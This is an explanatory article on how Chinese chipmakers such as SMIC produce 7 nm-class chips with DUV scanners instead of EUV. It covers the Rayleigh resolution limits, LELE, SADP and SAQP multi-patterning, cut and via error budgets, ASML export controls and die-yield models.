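# Making leading-edge chips without EUV equipment: DUV lithography, chiplets and chip stacking

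## What EUV lithography does and what a chipmaker lacks without it

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints microchip patterns with light that has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States use them for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese chipmakers therefore use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of which use 193 nm light. The largest of these chipmakers, the contract manufacturer SMIC, has still kept shrinking its circuits. In 2023 the electronics company Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC, and Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor, from late 2025, is made with a finer version of the same process.

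Chipmakers can make 7 nm chips without EUV, though the 2023 phone surprised people who believed otherwise. James pointed out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm products with 193 nm light. He expected this method to lengthen SMIC's production times and probably lower its yield, the share of dies that work. The reasons are in how a factory makes a chip and in a short formula from optics.

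### How a factory builds a chip

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across, on which a factory makes many copies of a circuit at once. A die is one of those copies, a rectangle of silicon cut from the finished wafer. A package is the housing that protects one or more dies and connects them to a circuit board. A chiplet is a small die designed to work with others in one package as a single processor.

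The factory builds the circuit in layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above them. Each layer takes up to seven steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The factory deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. A scanner then projects the pattern for that layer onto the resist. The pattern is on a mask, a plate that typically carries it at four times its final size, and the scanner's optics shrink the image. Baking and developing turn the exposed resist into a stencil. Reactive gases then etch the pattern into the film beneath through the stencil's openings. For some layers, the factory also fires ions into the silicon to adjust its electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and can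 last six months.

A scanner exposes the wafer one small rectangle at a time. In ASML's EUV machines the rectangle measures at most 26 by 33 mm, according to product details on Environmental Expert, an equipment marketplace. This maximum area, 858 mm², also limits the size of an ordinary single die. Each new pattern has to line up with the one before it, and the accuracy of this alignment is called overlay. A line of the right width can still ruin the die if it is a few nanometres out of place.

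Only a few layers need the finest lines. SMIC and most of its rivals have for years used a type of transistor called the finFET, in which current flows through a thin upright fin of silicon. A strip called the gate crosses the fin and switches the current on or off. Fins and gates repeat at very close intervals. The lowest metal layers need nearly the same spacing because they connect neighbouring transistors, while the wires higher up can be much wider. According to the industry roadmap ITRS's *Lithography* (2018), fins have the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) in a finFET chip. The roadmap also lists small holes, which connect one layer to another, and cuts, which divide long lines into separate pieces, among the hardest patterns to print. No scanner can space holes or cuts as tightly as plain lines.

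DUV machines print most layers even in chips that also use EUV. A chipmaker without EUV lacks the tool used for the remaining layers, which largely determine how closely the transistors can be packed.

### The finest lines one exposure can print

The Rayleigh formula gives the smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in a single exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, including the illumination angle, mask corrections and resist behaviour. Engineers can lower k₁ by improving these, but ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

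The limit follows from diffraction. Evenly spaced lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, and the closer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens has to catch at least two neighbouring beams, because their interference reproduces the lines on the wafer. The smallest pitch (the full distance from one line to the next) is achieved when the two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens, and it equals the wavelength divided by twice the aperture. The smallest half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × wavelength / aperture. A better resist cannot lower this limit for a single exposure.

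The aperture of a DUV scanner is also limited. With air between the lens and the wafer, it cannot exceed 1. Immersion scanners fill the gap with water, which bends 193 nm light more strongly than air does and allows an aperture of 1.35. ASML shipped its first scanner with that aperture in 2007 and has not exceeded it in DUV since, including in the much later model described in its *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*. According to *Analysis of Lithography Based Approaches In development of Semi Conductors* (2015), a higher aperture would require lens materials and liquids that the industry did not have at the time.

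With these values the formula gives:

- immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm half-pitch, or a pitch of 71.5 nm
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 10.2 nm half-pitch, or a pitch of 20.5 nm

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the DUV light used in immersion lithography, but the smallest pitch it can print is only 3.5 times smaller because EUV machines have a smaller numerical aperture. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines have to focus it with mirrors, and the standard model has a quarter of the aperture of a DUV immersion machine, which has water between the lens and the wafer.

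No factory runs at the theoretical resolution limit, because the image there has too little contrast to tolerate small errors of focus or dose. The announcement *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007) reported a demonstrated resolution of 36.5 nm, which corresponds to a pitch of 73 nm. M. David Levenson, editor of the trade journal *Microlithography World*, gave the nominal resolution of that machine's lens as 38 nm. *Advanced scanning probe lithography* (2015) put the practical limit at a pitch of about 80 nm.

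EUV production stays further above its resolution limit than DUV production does. Standard EUV machines resolve 13 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*. The Belgian research institute imec and ASML showed single-exposure lines at a 28 nm pitch in 2021, and imec's patterning director told Printed Electronics Now (2021) that this brought the scanner very close to its limit for volume manufacturing. Noise is part of the reason for the difference. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same energy dose delivers far fewer photons, and random variation in where they land roughens the edges of the lines.

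| Single exposure | Immersion DUV | Standard EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Theoretical finest pitch (k₁ = 0.25) | 71.5 nm | 20.5 nm |
| Pitch at nominal resolution | 76 nm | 26 nm |
| Practical pitch in production | about 80 nm | about 28 nm |
| k₁ at the practical pitch | 0.28 | 0.34 |

ASML has begun to ship EUV scanners with a larger aperture of 0.55, which lowers the formula's floor to 12.3 nm. It expects them to start supporting volume production in 2027. In 2025 imec used one to make metal lines at a 20 nm pitch with a single exposure, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Imec achieves new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography*.

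Before EUV entered production, imec expected it to be used first in the critical metal layers of 7 nm chips, at pitches of 36 to 40 nm. A single DUV exposure cannot print lines this close together, but a factory can make them by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several exposures or from thin films grown along the sides of printed lines. Halving an 80 nm pitch gives 40 nm, so the 7 nm generation was at the limit of what simple doubling could do.

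SMIC has since gone past that limit. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nm in the Kirin 9030. To reach that pitch by halving, SMIC would have to print at 65 nm, below the 71.5 nm floor. Dividing by four allows an easy starting pitch of 130 nm but takes many more steps. An EUV scanner can print lines at a 32.5 nm pitch in one exposure.

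So at these dimensions a chipmaker without EUV can still print the fine lines, but it needs more steps to do so. ASML, which sells EUV machines, says that single-exposure EUV reduces the number of masks and process steps and improves yield. Independent accounts of SMIC's process also describe the extra work required without EUV. SMIC now appears to expose some layers up to four times, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, and each added exposure is another chance of a defect.

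### Why node names mislead

Chipmakers label their process generations, or nodes, with lengths such as 7 nm and 5 nm. Decades ago the label roughly matched a dimension on the chip, but it no longer does. The critical metal lines repeat every 36 to 40 nm on a 7 nm chip and typically every 28 nm on a 5 nm chip.

SMIC's labels are even vaguer. N+2 and N+3 are the second and third generations of its 7 nm-class process. The Kirin 9030, made on N+3, has a metal pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, which are made on a node called 18A (for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm). Neither this one pitch nor the node names, which suggest a large Intel lead, are much use for comparing the two processes. Intel's process packs in more transistors and runs more efficiently, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*,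 partly because it uses a newer type of transistor and delivers power from the back of the wafer.

Ahmad and Wagner put the density of N+3 level with that of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. The analysis firm TechInsights examined the chip under a microscope and found that N+3 still scales significantly worse than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A claim that SMIC has "reached 5 nm" is therefore of very little use without a measured pitch or density.

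### Which scanners China can buy

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* attributes this to the Dutch government, acting under American pressure.

Export limits on immersion DUV machines came in steps. Since 1 September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and every later immersion model, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). The Dutch government decides case by case, but ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect these machines from 2024 on. In October 2023, the United States restricted certain mid-range immersion scanners bound for a limited number of advanced factories. The Dutch government then partly revoked a licence it had granted for two of the newer models, which affected a few customers in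 China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

In September 2024 the Netherlands took over from the United States as the licensing authority for two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) describes this as a technical change, and it changed little about what China could buy. A few days later the Dutch government said that spare parts and software updates for controlled machines also need a licence, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. The European Union put immersion scanners on its common control list in November 2025, with no practical change for ASML.

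| ASML scanner | Position of Chinese buyers, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV, all models | Never delivered |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and later | Dutch licence needed since September 2023; ASML told customers not to expect delivery from 2024 |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and 1980i | Dutch licence needed since September 2024; U.S. rules restrict sales to certain advanced factories |
| Older "dry" DUV, without water | Outside these scanner rules, though U.S. limits on dealings with listed firms still apply |

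The immersion machines China can still buy have the same 1.35 numerical aperture as the restricted ones, so the DUV controls don't change the 71.5 nm minimum pitch for a single exposure. They do limit how accurately Chinese factories can align exposures. The immersion model available to China has an overlay of 1.6 nm, according to heise online, compared with less than 1 nm for ASML's latest. That difference may be tolerable for a layer printed in one exposure, but it matters more when a layer requires several.

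China still buys a great deal of equipment under these rules. Customers there accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and ASML expects a share of around 20% in 2026. Chinese firms have also reportedly started to mass-produce immersion scanners of their own, according to Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in April 2026, would go much further. It would ban the sale of immersion DUV scanners to any factory in China, including those that make older kinds of chip (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). Allies would have 150 days to match the American restrictions before the Commerce Department had to apply them to foreign equipment itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).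 The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Its sponsors later softened the rules on etching equipment but kept those on immersion scanners in full (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*).

The proposal is not law. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, that the Dutch government is lobbying against it, and that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego has said it is too broad as written and may have to wait until 2027. The servicing ban would probably hurt first, because it would cover machines already running in Chinese factories.

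For now, a Chinese chipmaker has immersion scanners that print lines about 80 nm apart, and it can get more computing out of them in three ways. It can pattern more finely by using repeated passes to divide the printed pitch. It can redesign its circuits to fit more transistors on the same lines. Or it can put more silicon into each package by placing chiplets side by side or stacking dies.

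## Drawing fine lines with DUV in several passes

Chipmakers that work without EUV use both kinds of multi-patterning, repeated exposures and sidewall films, on different layers of the same chip.

### Splitting a pattern over several masks

Litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE) is the more direct method. Suppose a layer needs lines every 40 nm. Design software assigns alternate lines to masks A and B, so each mask has a pitch of 80 nm, which DUV can print in one exposure. The factory prints mask A and etches its lines into a hard mask, a tough film that preserves the pattern through the next steps. It then strips the resist, coats the wafer again, prints mask B with its lines offset 40 nm from the first set, and etches them into the same hard mask. A final etch transfers the combined pattern into the layer below.

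In theory this halves the pitch, but Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* credits LELE with a reduction of only 30%, which would take an 80 nm pitch to 56 nm. Alignment is the weak point. If mask B lands 3 nm too far to the right, gaps that should all be 20 nm wide alternate between 23 and 17 nm, and no later step corrects them. Each mask also needs its own full lithography cycle. According to SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved*, that cycle can take dozens of steps, including cleaning, baking and inspection.

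LELE remains useful for vias, the small connecting holes between layers. Ai, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EPE contribution analysis method of multiple patterning lithography*, modelled the lowest via layer of a 7 nm process. The closest holes are 42 nm apart, but any two holes on the same mask must be at least 110 nm apart, so the layer takes four masks. For each mask, the factory lays down two films, prints the holes and lines their walls with oxide to shrink them. It then etches the smaller holes into a nitride film that collects all four patterns, and burns off the remaining carbon film in an oxygen plasma. The published flow has 44 steps, four to prepare and then ten for each mask. This count treats coating, exposure and developing as one step.

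The designer has to draw a layout that the software can split. Three holes that all lie within 110 nm of one another can't be split between two masks, so either the designer moves one or the factory pays for a third mask. Ai and colleagues also avoid spacings of 1.3 to 1.7 times the minimum pitch, which print poorly, and keep the four masks about equally dense. Otherwise, the designer is fairly free to choose widths and positions with LELE.

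### Doubling lines with sidewall films

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) removes the second exposure, and with it the alignment between the two halves of the pattern. Raley, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes*, followed a wafer through the process under an electron microscope, from an 80 nm pitch to a 40 nm one. With idealised widths, the steps are:

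1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm. Etching trims them to a width of 20 nm and transfers them into a film below. These temporary lines are mandrels, and the gaps between them are 60 nm wide.
2. The factory grows an even film, 20 nm thick, over the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
3. A vertical etch clears the film from the tops and the floor. The film on the sidewalls stays, which gives each mandrel two spacers.
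4. A different etch removes the mandrels. The spacers now stand alone, 20 nm wide and 20 nm apart, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The spacers act as a stencil while the factory etches the layer underneath.

The thickness of the film sets the width of the lines, and deposition tools control thickness very well. The gaps are harder to keep equal because every other gap is where a mandrel stood, and the rest are the spaces left between neighbouring mandrels. If the mandrels come out 22 nm wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm, which engineers call pitch walking.

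### Quadrupling lines

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the same cycle twice. The spacers from the first round become the mandrels of the second.

To reach a pitch of 32 nm, the scanner prints mandrels 48 nm wide at a pitch of 128 nm, with gaps of 80 nm. The factory coats their sidewalls with a 16 nm film and removes the mandrels, leaving 16 nm lines every 64 nm. It etches these lines into a second mandrel film, adds another 16 nm film to the sidewalls and removes the mandrels again. This leaves 16 nm lines every 32 nm from a single, easy exposure. Ahmad and Wagner inferred the same 128 nm starting pitch for the fins of SMIC's N+3 process.

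The gaps now have three different origins. In each group of four, one gap is where the printed mandrel stood, two are where first-round spacers stood, and one is left over between neighbouring structures. *SAQP pitch walk metrology using single target metrology* describes these as three independent spaces, which several etching and deposition steps control. The geometry shows how a small error spreads:

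| Error in one step | Four successive gaps at a 32 nm pitch |
|---|---|
| None | 16, 16, 16, 16 nm |
| Printed mandrel 2 nm too wide | 18, 16, 14, 16 nm |
| First film 1 nm too thick | 16, 17, 14, 17 nm |
| Second film 1 nm too thick | 14, 16, 14, 16 nm |

A film only 1 nm too thick can thus leave neighbouring gaps that differ by 3 nm. In SADP, engineers can rebalance the gaps by changing the exposure dose, which makes the mandrels wider or narrower. In SAQP, however, changing the mandrel width moves space only between the first and third gaps in the table, so a dose change can't undo a film error. *Co-optimization of exposure dose and etch process for SAQP pitch walk control* concludes that lithography and etching will probably have to be tuned together.

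Pitch walking looks different under a microscope depending on the layer. Fins take the shape of the spacers, so the error leaves them equally wide but unevenly spaced. In a metal layer, the factory etches trenches between the spacers and fills them with copper, so the error produces wires of alternating width. Ahmad and Wagner saw this in N+3's finest metal layer, where the widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm.

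The roughness of a line made with spacers also differs from that of a directly printed line. Both edges of a spacer follow the same mandrel edge, so the line wanders from side to side but keeps its width. In the 30 nm pitch SAQP lines that Raley and colleagues measured, line width varied by about 6%, while the position of an edge varied by 10.5% of the line width. In the same study, lines printed directly by EUV at that pitch had about equally rough edges but less even gaps. At a 40 nm pitch, however, EUV gave more even gaps than SADP. Four of the five authors worked for Tokyo Electron, which sells deposition and etching machines, and EUV resists were less mature in 2018. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to think that SAQP fails because it draws poor lines.

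### Choosing a method for each layer

| Target pitch of parallel lines | Method | Typical layers in a 7 nm-class chip |
|---|---|---|
| 80 nm and above | One exposure | Middle and upper wiring |
| 40 to 80 nm | SADP, or LELE at looser pitches | Gates (56–57 nm), fine metal (40 nm) |
| 20 to 40 nm | SAQP | Fins (29–30 nm) |
| Below 20 nm | Three rounds of spacers | None |

The boundaries are the 80 nm practical limit divided by one, two and four. They are approximate. N+3, for example, has a metal layer at 38 nm that appears to use SADP, which would mean printing at 76 nm, the scanner's nominal resolution. The fin, gate and metal pitches come from a 2018 forecast by the consultancy IC Knowledge, which Raley and colleagues reproduce. In that forecast, contacts and vias at about 60 nm need three rounds of litho-etch, although gates at nearly the same pitch need only SADP. This is because gates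 are long parallel lines, while contacts are separate holes that sidewall films can't simply multiply wherever a circuit needs them.

A factory therefore patterns each layer with the fewest steps that can produce its pitch and shape. Using SAQP on every layer would add unnecessary steps to some layers and impose SAQP's layout rules on wiring that could otherwise be more flexible.

### Turning endless lines into circuits

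Spacer patterning produces long parallel lines, and the spacer wraps around the end of each mandrel and joins two of them. A circuit needs separate pieces, so the factory uses additional exposures to remove the loops and break up the lines. A cut mask opens the resist over part of a line so that an etch can remove that part. A block mask covers part of a planned trench so that part is never etched or filled with metal.

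imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* (2017) describes blocks on a 32 nm metal layer. After SAQP, imec coated the spacers with carbon, printed the block shapes in resist above it and etched away the rest of the carbon. Pillars 65 nm tall were left standing across the trenches. Their width along a trench determines the distance between the ends of two wires, for which imec's target was 21 nm.

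Imec printed these blocks with EUV. With DUV the layer needs three block masks, because the scanner can't print small shapes on neighbouring lines in the same exposure. In *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, a proposal on a patterning blog, chentfred assumes that cuts on one DUV mask must be about 100 nm apart. If the lines are assigned to three masks in rotation, cuts on neighbouring lines of the same mask are at least three lines apart, which at a 32 nm pitch is 96 nm, close to that limit. The number of masks can be higher in practice, as James reports that teardowns of Intel's 10 nm-class processes found three cut masks for the fins and four for the lowest metal layer.

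These steps restrict the layout much more than LELE does. All the lines in a layer run in one direction, so a wire can turn a corner only by going through a via to another layer. *Overlay and edge placement control strategies for the 7nm node* (Mulkens, Hanna and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this with EUV, which allows arbitrary two-dimensional shapes. Lines sit on a fixed grid and come in only a few widths. Unused lines often stay on the chip as dummy metal, which slows signals and raises power consumption, according to imec's *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications* (2019).

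### Adding up the errors

Edge placement error is the distance between where an edge ends up on the wafer and where the design put it. It combines alignment errors and width errors. If the errors are independent, their squares add.

In the via simulation by Ai and colleagues, printing, deposition and etching made the gap between two holes on different masks vary by 4.5 nm, at three standard deviations. The researchers then shifted each mask at random by 4 nm, also at three standard deviations. The gap depends on the positions of both masks, so the rule predicts a total variation of √(4.5² + 4² + 4²) = 7.2 nm, which matches the simulation. The average gap hardly changed, so this kind of overlay error causes problems in the rare cases where the gap is extreme.

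A cut on SAQP lines can fail by missing part of its own line, which leaves a sliver that still conducts, or by reaching the next line and damaging it. Mack and Adel (2023), in *Overlay and Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics*, give formulas for both failures. At a 32 nm pitch, lines and gaps are each 16 nm wide. A cut 32 nm across extends 8 nm beyond its own line on either side and stops 8 nm short of the next line, so the tolerance for both failures is 8 nm, a quarter of the pitch.

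The table uses the error sizes that Mack and Adel consider reasonable for a 28 nm pitch and a cut printed with EUV. A width error counts at half its size because it is split between two edges.

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the cut | 1.20 nm | 0.36 nm² |
| Width of the line | 0.92 nm | 0.21 nm² |
| Overlay remaining after correction | 0.80 nm | 0.64 nm² |
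| Random placement of cut and line | 0.64 nm | 0.41 nm² |
| **Total, missing its own line** | **1.27 nm** | **1.62 nm²** |
| Width of the gap, from mandrel and spacer errors | 0.99 nm | 0.93 nm² |
| **Total, reaching the next line** | **1.60 nm** | **2.56 nm²** |

(The gap contributes slightly less than its full variance because it shares an edge with the line.)

Keeping failures to one cut in a million, a lenient standard for a processor with billions of transistors, requires a tolerance of 4.75 standard deviations. That is 6.1 nm for the cut's own line and 7.6 nm for the next one. The available tolerance is 8 nm, so only 0.4 nm is left for any steady misalignment between the two patterns. If the overlay term rises from 0.8 to 1.2 nm, the requirement for the next line becomes 8.7 nm, more than the 8 nm available.

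Imec's own assessment at 32 nm was more optimistic. Imec compared the same ±8 nm budget with a measured variation of about 6 nm at three standard deviations, and judged the margin sufficient. But 8 nm is then only four standard deviations, so about 60 block ends in a million would fall outside the budget, though some of those would only narrow a neighbouring wire. Mack and Adel object to the three-sigma convention, which is nearly an industry standard, because it generally doesn't correspond to the failure rate that a chipmaker needs.

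Multi-patterning also makes overlay worse. When one layer consists of several exposures, the next layer can align directly to only one of them, and its position relative to the others depends on a chain of earlier alignments. *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes* (2015) estimates that such chains can double the overlay error. Films on the wafer can add error that doesn't come from the scanner. In one comparison in the same paper, a titanium nitride film warped the wafer and added 2.8 nm. Spacer patterning needs many films, so a factory has to control their stress as well as their thickness.

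### Counting masks and steps against EUV

For a metal layer at a 30 to 32 nm pitch, published process papers give these exposure counts:

| Scheme | Exposures |
|---|---|
| SAQP with two DUV cut masks (Raley and colleagues) | 3 |
| SAQP with three DUV block masks (imec) | 4 |
| SAQP with one EUV block mask (imec) | 2 |
| Everything in one EUV exposure (both) | 1 |

Intel's four cut masks would bring the total for its lowest metal layer to five. All of these counts are well below what ASML forecast before 7 nm production began. The company claimed that some layers could need as many as 13 rounds of patterning without EUV, according to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze says ASML*.

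For a chipmaker without EUV, most of the extra cost comes from printing the small shapes, the blocks and vias, with DUV. Imec estimated that switching these to EUV, while keeping DUV for the lines, would cut costs by 20%. Printing the lines with EUV as well would save only another 3%.

Some layers may also need more than one EUV exposure. Imec found that very small gaps between wire ends are hard to print in the same exposure as the wires, and SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, argues that even at a 40 nm pitch EUV may need a separate cut mask. For such layers, the fair comparison is between two EUV exposures and four or five DUV exposures.

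Published step counts are scarcer than mask counts. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel compared a single exposure on ASML's newest EUV scanner with an existing metal scheme that uses pitch splitting and two cut masks, and takes three exposures and more than 40 process steps. All three exposures used EUV, but the sequence resembles SADP with DUV cuts, and SAQP adds a second round of spacers. For Intel 4, its first EUV process, Intel said EUV cut the number of steps by a factor of three to five in the layers that use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Debuts Meteor Lake Die, 'Intel 4' Node*.

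Over a whole chip the difference is smaller. Intel 4 uses 20% fewer masks than the DUV process before it, and *Intel 4 Process Node In Detail* (Smith, 2022) reports that the count would have risen by about 30% if Intel had kept using multi-patterning. So EUV removed roughly 38% of the masks the design would otherwise have needed (0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62). According to James, the total number of process steps fell by only 5% from the previous generation. Most of the steps in making a chip are in layers and processes that EUV doesn't affect.

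### How far the lines can go, and why the cuts stop first

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) divides the pitch by four, which reduces the practical limit of 80 nm to 20 nm and the theoretical limit of 71.5 nm to 17.9 nm. *Unraveling DRAM SAQP Process Complexity With Monte Carlo Virtual Fabrication* describes SAQP as widely used for the 22 to 26 nm pitches of advanced memory chips, whose patterns are very regular. Imec has made lines at a 21 nm pitch with SAQP. It has also used three rounds of spacers to go from a 128 nm pitch to 16 nm. The 16 nm pitch lines had low roughness, but imec called the process flow extremely long and complex.

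The tolerance for cuts shrinks with the pitch, but overlay and random errors do not. At a 24 nm pitch, a quarter of the pitch is 6 nm, but with the error sizes in the table above, a cut needs 6.1 nm just to sever its own line. Even perfect average alignment would therefore miss the one-in-a-million standard. As the pitch shrinks, cuts put the next line at risk sooner, from about 30 nm. More cut masks would not help, since each has its own overlay error.

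Self-aligned cuts relax this limit. The factory makes alternate lines from two different materials and uses an etch that removes only one of them, so a cut can overlap the neighbouring line without damaging it. At a 32 nm pitch the nearest line of the same material is 64 nm away, so the cut can be 64 nm across and the tolerance triples to 24 nm. But SemiWiki points out that the two materials need separate masks, and chentfred expects two DUV masks for each. The etch also has to be almost perfectly selective, or it will eat into the neighbouring line.

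SMIC appears to be working on this problem. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, analyses a patent application that the company first filed in October 2024, with a target pitch of 24 nm. The application describes a chip with some zones made by SAQP and others by LELE. The LELE zones have pitches down to 38 nm and give the designer more freedom. chentfred counts one mask for the lines in the SAQP zone and up to four for cuts and blocks. In SMIC's method, some of these masks also pattern the LELE zone, so the total stays at five. The application shows what SMIC is considering, but not whether it can make such a layer with a usable yield.

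Vias are even harder to print. Halving the spacing between holes in both directions puts four times as many in the same area, but one DUV mask can still print only as many as before, so the number of masks can rise fourfold. Ai and colleagues already needed four masks for holes 42 nm apart. If the metal trenches define one side of each hole, the mask can use larger, less precise openings. SemiWiki argues that with suitably restricted layouts a single DUV mask could then be enough for the vias, and that a DUV process might need no more masks than an EUV one. The designer would have to place every wire end and via where those few masks can pattern it.

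## Controlling yield, time and cost under repeated patterning

Repeated patterning costs a chipmaker money because the factory does more work on every wafer and usually gets fewer working dies from it. The drop in working dies depends heavily on die size, so a process that is good enough for phone chips can be very poor for AI processors.

### How yield depends on die size

Defect density is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. If a process has defect density D and a die has area A, the average die has D × A defects. A die works only if it has none. When defects fall independently and at random, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of that:

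yield = exp(−D × A)

*‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) describes a defect density below 0.5 per cm² as usually good. The table applies the formula to a 1.4 cm² phone chip, about the size of the Kirin 9030, and a 6 cm² AI die. A 300 mm wafer holds about 450 of these phone chips or 90 of the AI dies.

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip yield | Good phone chips per wafer | AI die yield | Good AI dies per wafer |
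|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 391 | 55% | 49 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 317 | 22% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 223 | 5% | 4 |

Halving the defect density from 0.5 to 0.25 gives the chipmaker 42% more phone chips but more than four times as many AI dies. In a separate estimate, the research group Epoch AI assumes that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip and calculates that the same process would yield only 12% on an 800 mm² die.

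Real defects tend to cluster, so some dies collect several while others escape. For this reason *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* describes the Poisson formula as badly pessimistic for large chips. Two cost models for chiplets, *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) and *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026), use the negative binomial formula instead:

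yield = (1 + D × A / α)^(−α)

A smaller α means stronger clustering, and the result approaches the Poisson value as α grows. With an illustrative α of 3, the AI die's yield at 0.5 defects per cm² rises from 5% to 12.5%, while the phone chip's rises only from 50% to 53%. Large dies still have much lower yields, but a Poisson estimate for an AI processor is probably too low.

### Small losses over many steps

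When each step spares a certain share of the dies, the shares multiply. Losses that look trivial in a single step become serious over a long sequence:

| Dies lost in each step | Lost after 40 steps | Lost after 100 steps | Lost after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 33% | 63% | 87% |

The yield lost at each step also grows with die size. If each added step leaves 0.001 fatal defects per cm², one step ruins 0.14% of the phone chips above and 0.6% of the AI dies. A hundred such steps add 0.1 defects per cm² and ruin 13% of the phone chips and 45% of the AI dies that would otherwise have worked. Intel's pitch-split metal layer took more than 40 steps, so a few such layers are enough to add 100.

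The number of extra masks is a poor guide to yield by itself, because a factory that halves the defects left by each step can double the number of steps without losing more dies.

### How trouble shows in the factory

Particles and similar random defects fit the formulas above, but overlay errors behave differently because a drift shifts millions of features in the same direction at once. At a 32 nm pitch, a cut has 8 nm of room before it reaches the next line. Suppose a chip has a billion cuts, and the distance to the next line varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 nm. That is tighter than the 1.6 nm in the earlier error budget, but a chip with a billion cuts can't tolerate failures of one in a million. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, a steady misalignment has this effect:

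| Steady misalignment | Average failed cuts per chip | Yield from cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nm | 0.03 | 97% |
| 0.5 nm | 0.2 | 81% |
| 1.0 nm | 2.7 | 7% |
| 1.5 nm | 30 | practically zero |

The first half-nanometre of drift ruins about a sixth of the dies, and the next half-nanometre ruins nearly all the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* makes the general point that transistor performance degrades gradually as a process gets harder to control, while metal-layer yield can collapse abruptly once errors exceed the overlay budget.

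Engineers can catch some overlay errors early by measuring after the resist is developed and before etching, when they can still strip the resist and print the pattern again. Each repeat uses scanner time, and a rising rework rate is an early sign of trouble. Poorly maintained machines also lower yield. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* reports that SMIC had more breakdowns and more defective chips because spare parts for its DUV scanners were hard to get, it lacked engineers to maintain its machines, and foreign suppliers were reluctant to service them.

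Production also takes longer. Analysts at JP Morgan estimated that SMIC needs about six months from starting a wafer to completing the chips, and two more for packaging and module assembly, according to 3DTested. Six months is at the top of the range ASML gives for chipmaking in general. Such a long wait slows learning, because an engineer who changes an early step has to wait about half a year to confirm the result on finished chips, although test structures on the wafer give earlier hints. At that pace, a line that starts 10,000 wafers a month has 60,000 in progress, and a fault found only in the final test may already affect many of them.

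Low yield can also show in the products on sale, because a chipmaker can switch off a defective core and sell the die as a cheaper model. For the 6 cm² AI die at 0.25 defects per cm², the Poisson formula gives 22% of dies with no defect and 33% with exactly one. If interchangeable cores fill 60% of the area and the chip can work without one of them, another 20% of the dies become saleable, which raises the yield from 22% to 42%. Quoted yields of 20% and 40% could therefore describe the same wafers, depending on whether partly disabled dies count.

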